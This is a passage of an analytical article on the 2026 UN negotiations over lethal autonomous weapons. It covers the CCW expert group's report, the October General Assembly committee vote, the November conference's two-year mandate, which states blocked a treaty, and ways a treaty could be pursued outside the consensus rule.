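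Delegations also removed some of the detail. In the UN's machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of "fundamental changes" that "a few delegations" had brought "at last minute". Two diplomatic sources told Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin that the United States and Russia had proposed the late changes. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that the two countries had removed a requirement for a person to check targets that AI had identified. The official complaints fit these reports, but neither Panama nor Austria named the delegations responsible in its statement.

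In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system "is capable of" and not on the purpose of its design. Delegations had considered and rejected wording based on purpose. This closes the loophole in the Pentagon's definitions, which depend partly on how an army intends to use a weapon. Under the group's description, as under the Pentagon's approach, a class of targets such as tanks in general doesn't count as a specific group that a person has selected. But the group also limited its description to weapons that use lethal force, a change that Israel welcomed, according to another UN transcript. A drone that finds and jams radars by itself would presumably fall outside the description.

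The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September, though the chair had stopped the clock so that delegations could continue into the night. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the result "significantly watered down". In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". Both descriptions are defensible, because countries that had disagreed for ten years agreed on a text, partly by removing points they disagreed on. The report isn't binding. It recommended that the CCW's review conference in November endorse the elements and decide, again by consensus, how to continue.

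### The October vote and the November conference

In October the First Committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted in favour and that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The United States had not opposed the 2023 resolution. India had, but it did not vote against this one. Such General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so the vote put political pressure on the CCW but did not oblige states to negotiate.

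A state can support negotiations and hope that they end in a political declaration, so the figure of 163 doesn't mean that 163 governments want a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries backing a treaty at the November conference, according to Anews. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, puts the number at around 100. Some of these countries may not be among the CCW's 128 parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states as ready to negotiate, of which 66 were parties.

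The conference opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November, hours late. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, says their effort fell short. States instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

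The word "elaborate" already appeared in the group's 2021 mandate, quoted in a UN (2022) document, which was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". What the group is to elaborate has since changed from possible measures to elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. This progress is real but slow, and the CCW has moved faster from a similarly open start. In December 2002 its parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions, and within a year they had adopted a binding protocol. But that mandate included the word "negotiate", which opponents of a treaty kept out of the mandate on autonomous weapons.

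Anews also reports that the new instrument is to address how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states implement it. A government that dislikes the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel systems can now argue that the ban goes beyond existing law and therefore beyond the mandate. Supporters can reply that the mandate also covers "other possible measures".

### Who blocked a stronger mandate

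Press accounts agree that the consensus rule blocked a negotiating mandate, but they differ on who was to blame. The Associated Press reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States, and that advocacy groups attributed most of the obstruction to Russia. Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The Guardian's account, relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of acting in bad faith, while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept.

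Russia's official statement in September was more cooperative in tone, but in it Russia announced in advance that it would accept more talks and oppose a treaty. Its delegate promised "the necessary constructive contribution" and wanted the expert group to continue as "a forum for discussions". He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how people control its weapons. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm under the law of war.

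Russia went further in November. According to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, it objected on the first day to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. This forced the meeting into an informal format, and Russia later demanded changes to unrelated passages. The conference agreed its two-year mandate early on Saturday morning. HeadTopics, whose account stops on Friday afternoon, says the talks collapsed without a decision.

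The United States was more helpful about procedure, but it didn't support the seven states' goal. It had voted against the October resolution, and HeadTopics reports that it proposed spreading any negotiations over five years, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted one year. American delegates said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had discussed human control over autonomous weapons at a summit that week. An understanding between the two countries could matter a good deal, though outsiders would find it even harder to check than a treaty.

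Israel also voted against the resolution, and Türkiye had declared in September that the group's work shouldn't become a step towards a binding instrument. If Russia had dropped its objections, at least one of these governments might well have objected instead. Because Russia was already objecting, they didn't have to decide in public whether to do so. It therefore seems fair to blame Russia for most of the lost time, but not to blame it alone for the lack of a treaty mandate.

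China's position is less clear. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a "mutually acceptable mandate", and in November the Guardian counted it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But in a 2022 paper to the expert group, China described a weapon as unacceptable only if it had all of five features, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it killed indiscriminately. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban based on that definition and give up almost nothing.

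According to the same account, Ukraine was also among the states that would support or accept a protocol, although it is testing drones that choose their own targets. The two are compatible if the protocol puts few restrictions on attacks against military equipment.

The Guardian's account is least convincing on western Europe. It lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that opposed binding law, but also says that European and NATO members supported a new protocol or were open to one. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that in 2025 France and Germany had joined 40 other states in calling the draft ready for negotiation. HeadTopics reports that France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, which would explain why reporters put it on both sides. Britain's September statement asked for a new mandate that kept everyone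 on board and avoided the word "negotiate".

### The consensus rule and the way around it

Under the consensus rule, delegates usually don't vote. The president asks whether anyone objects, and the decision passes if nobody does, so one party can stop it even if the other 127 want it. The threat of an objection is often enough, because drafters remove sentences they expect a party to object to, and an objection carries more leverage the longer a meeting runs. Parties can block procedural decisions the same way, and such disputes also kept the November conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules. This disappointed Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, according to Anews.

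The rule keeps the countries that build most autonomous weapons in the talks, and a treaty without them would leave much of the problem unaddressed. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would divide states further. South Korea and India made similar points about rival sets of rules.

A state can have reason to veto a CCW protocol even though protocols bind only the states that join them, because a protocol would give voters, allies and courts a standard for judging states that don't join. Türkiye showed this concern when it insisted that its agreement to the September text didn't mean that the text reflected customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty.

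States that want a treaty could negotiate one without the opponents. They could meet by themselves, as states did for mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, or ask the General Assembly, which decides by vote, to start the talks. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to three. The October vote suggests that a similar majority might exist for autonomous weapons, but states such as South Africa would first have to give up on the CCW.

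Outside the CCW, governments could write the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel systems into a treaty without American or Russian permission. Members could refuse to export components for the banned weapons or to let allies use those weapons from members' bases. A strict treaty might gain members later. China, for example, abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but joined it in 2020.

A treaty couldn't bind the United States, Russia or Israel against their will, and it couldn't make them open their attack logs to inspectors. A country that joined and expected to fight one of them would face the kind of one-sided limit that the Baltic states and Finland rejected for mines. Ukraine would be in the hardest position, because it would have to promise not to use autonomous weapons against Russian infantry while Russia had made no such promise.
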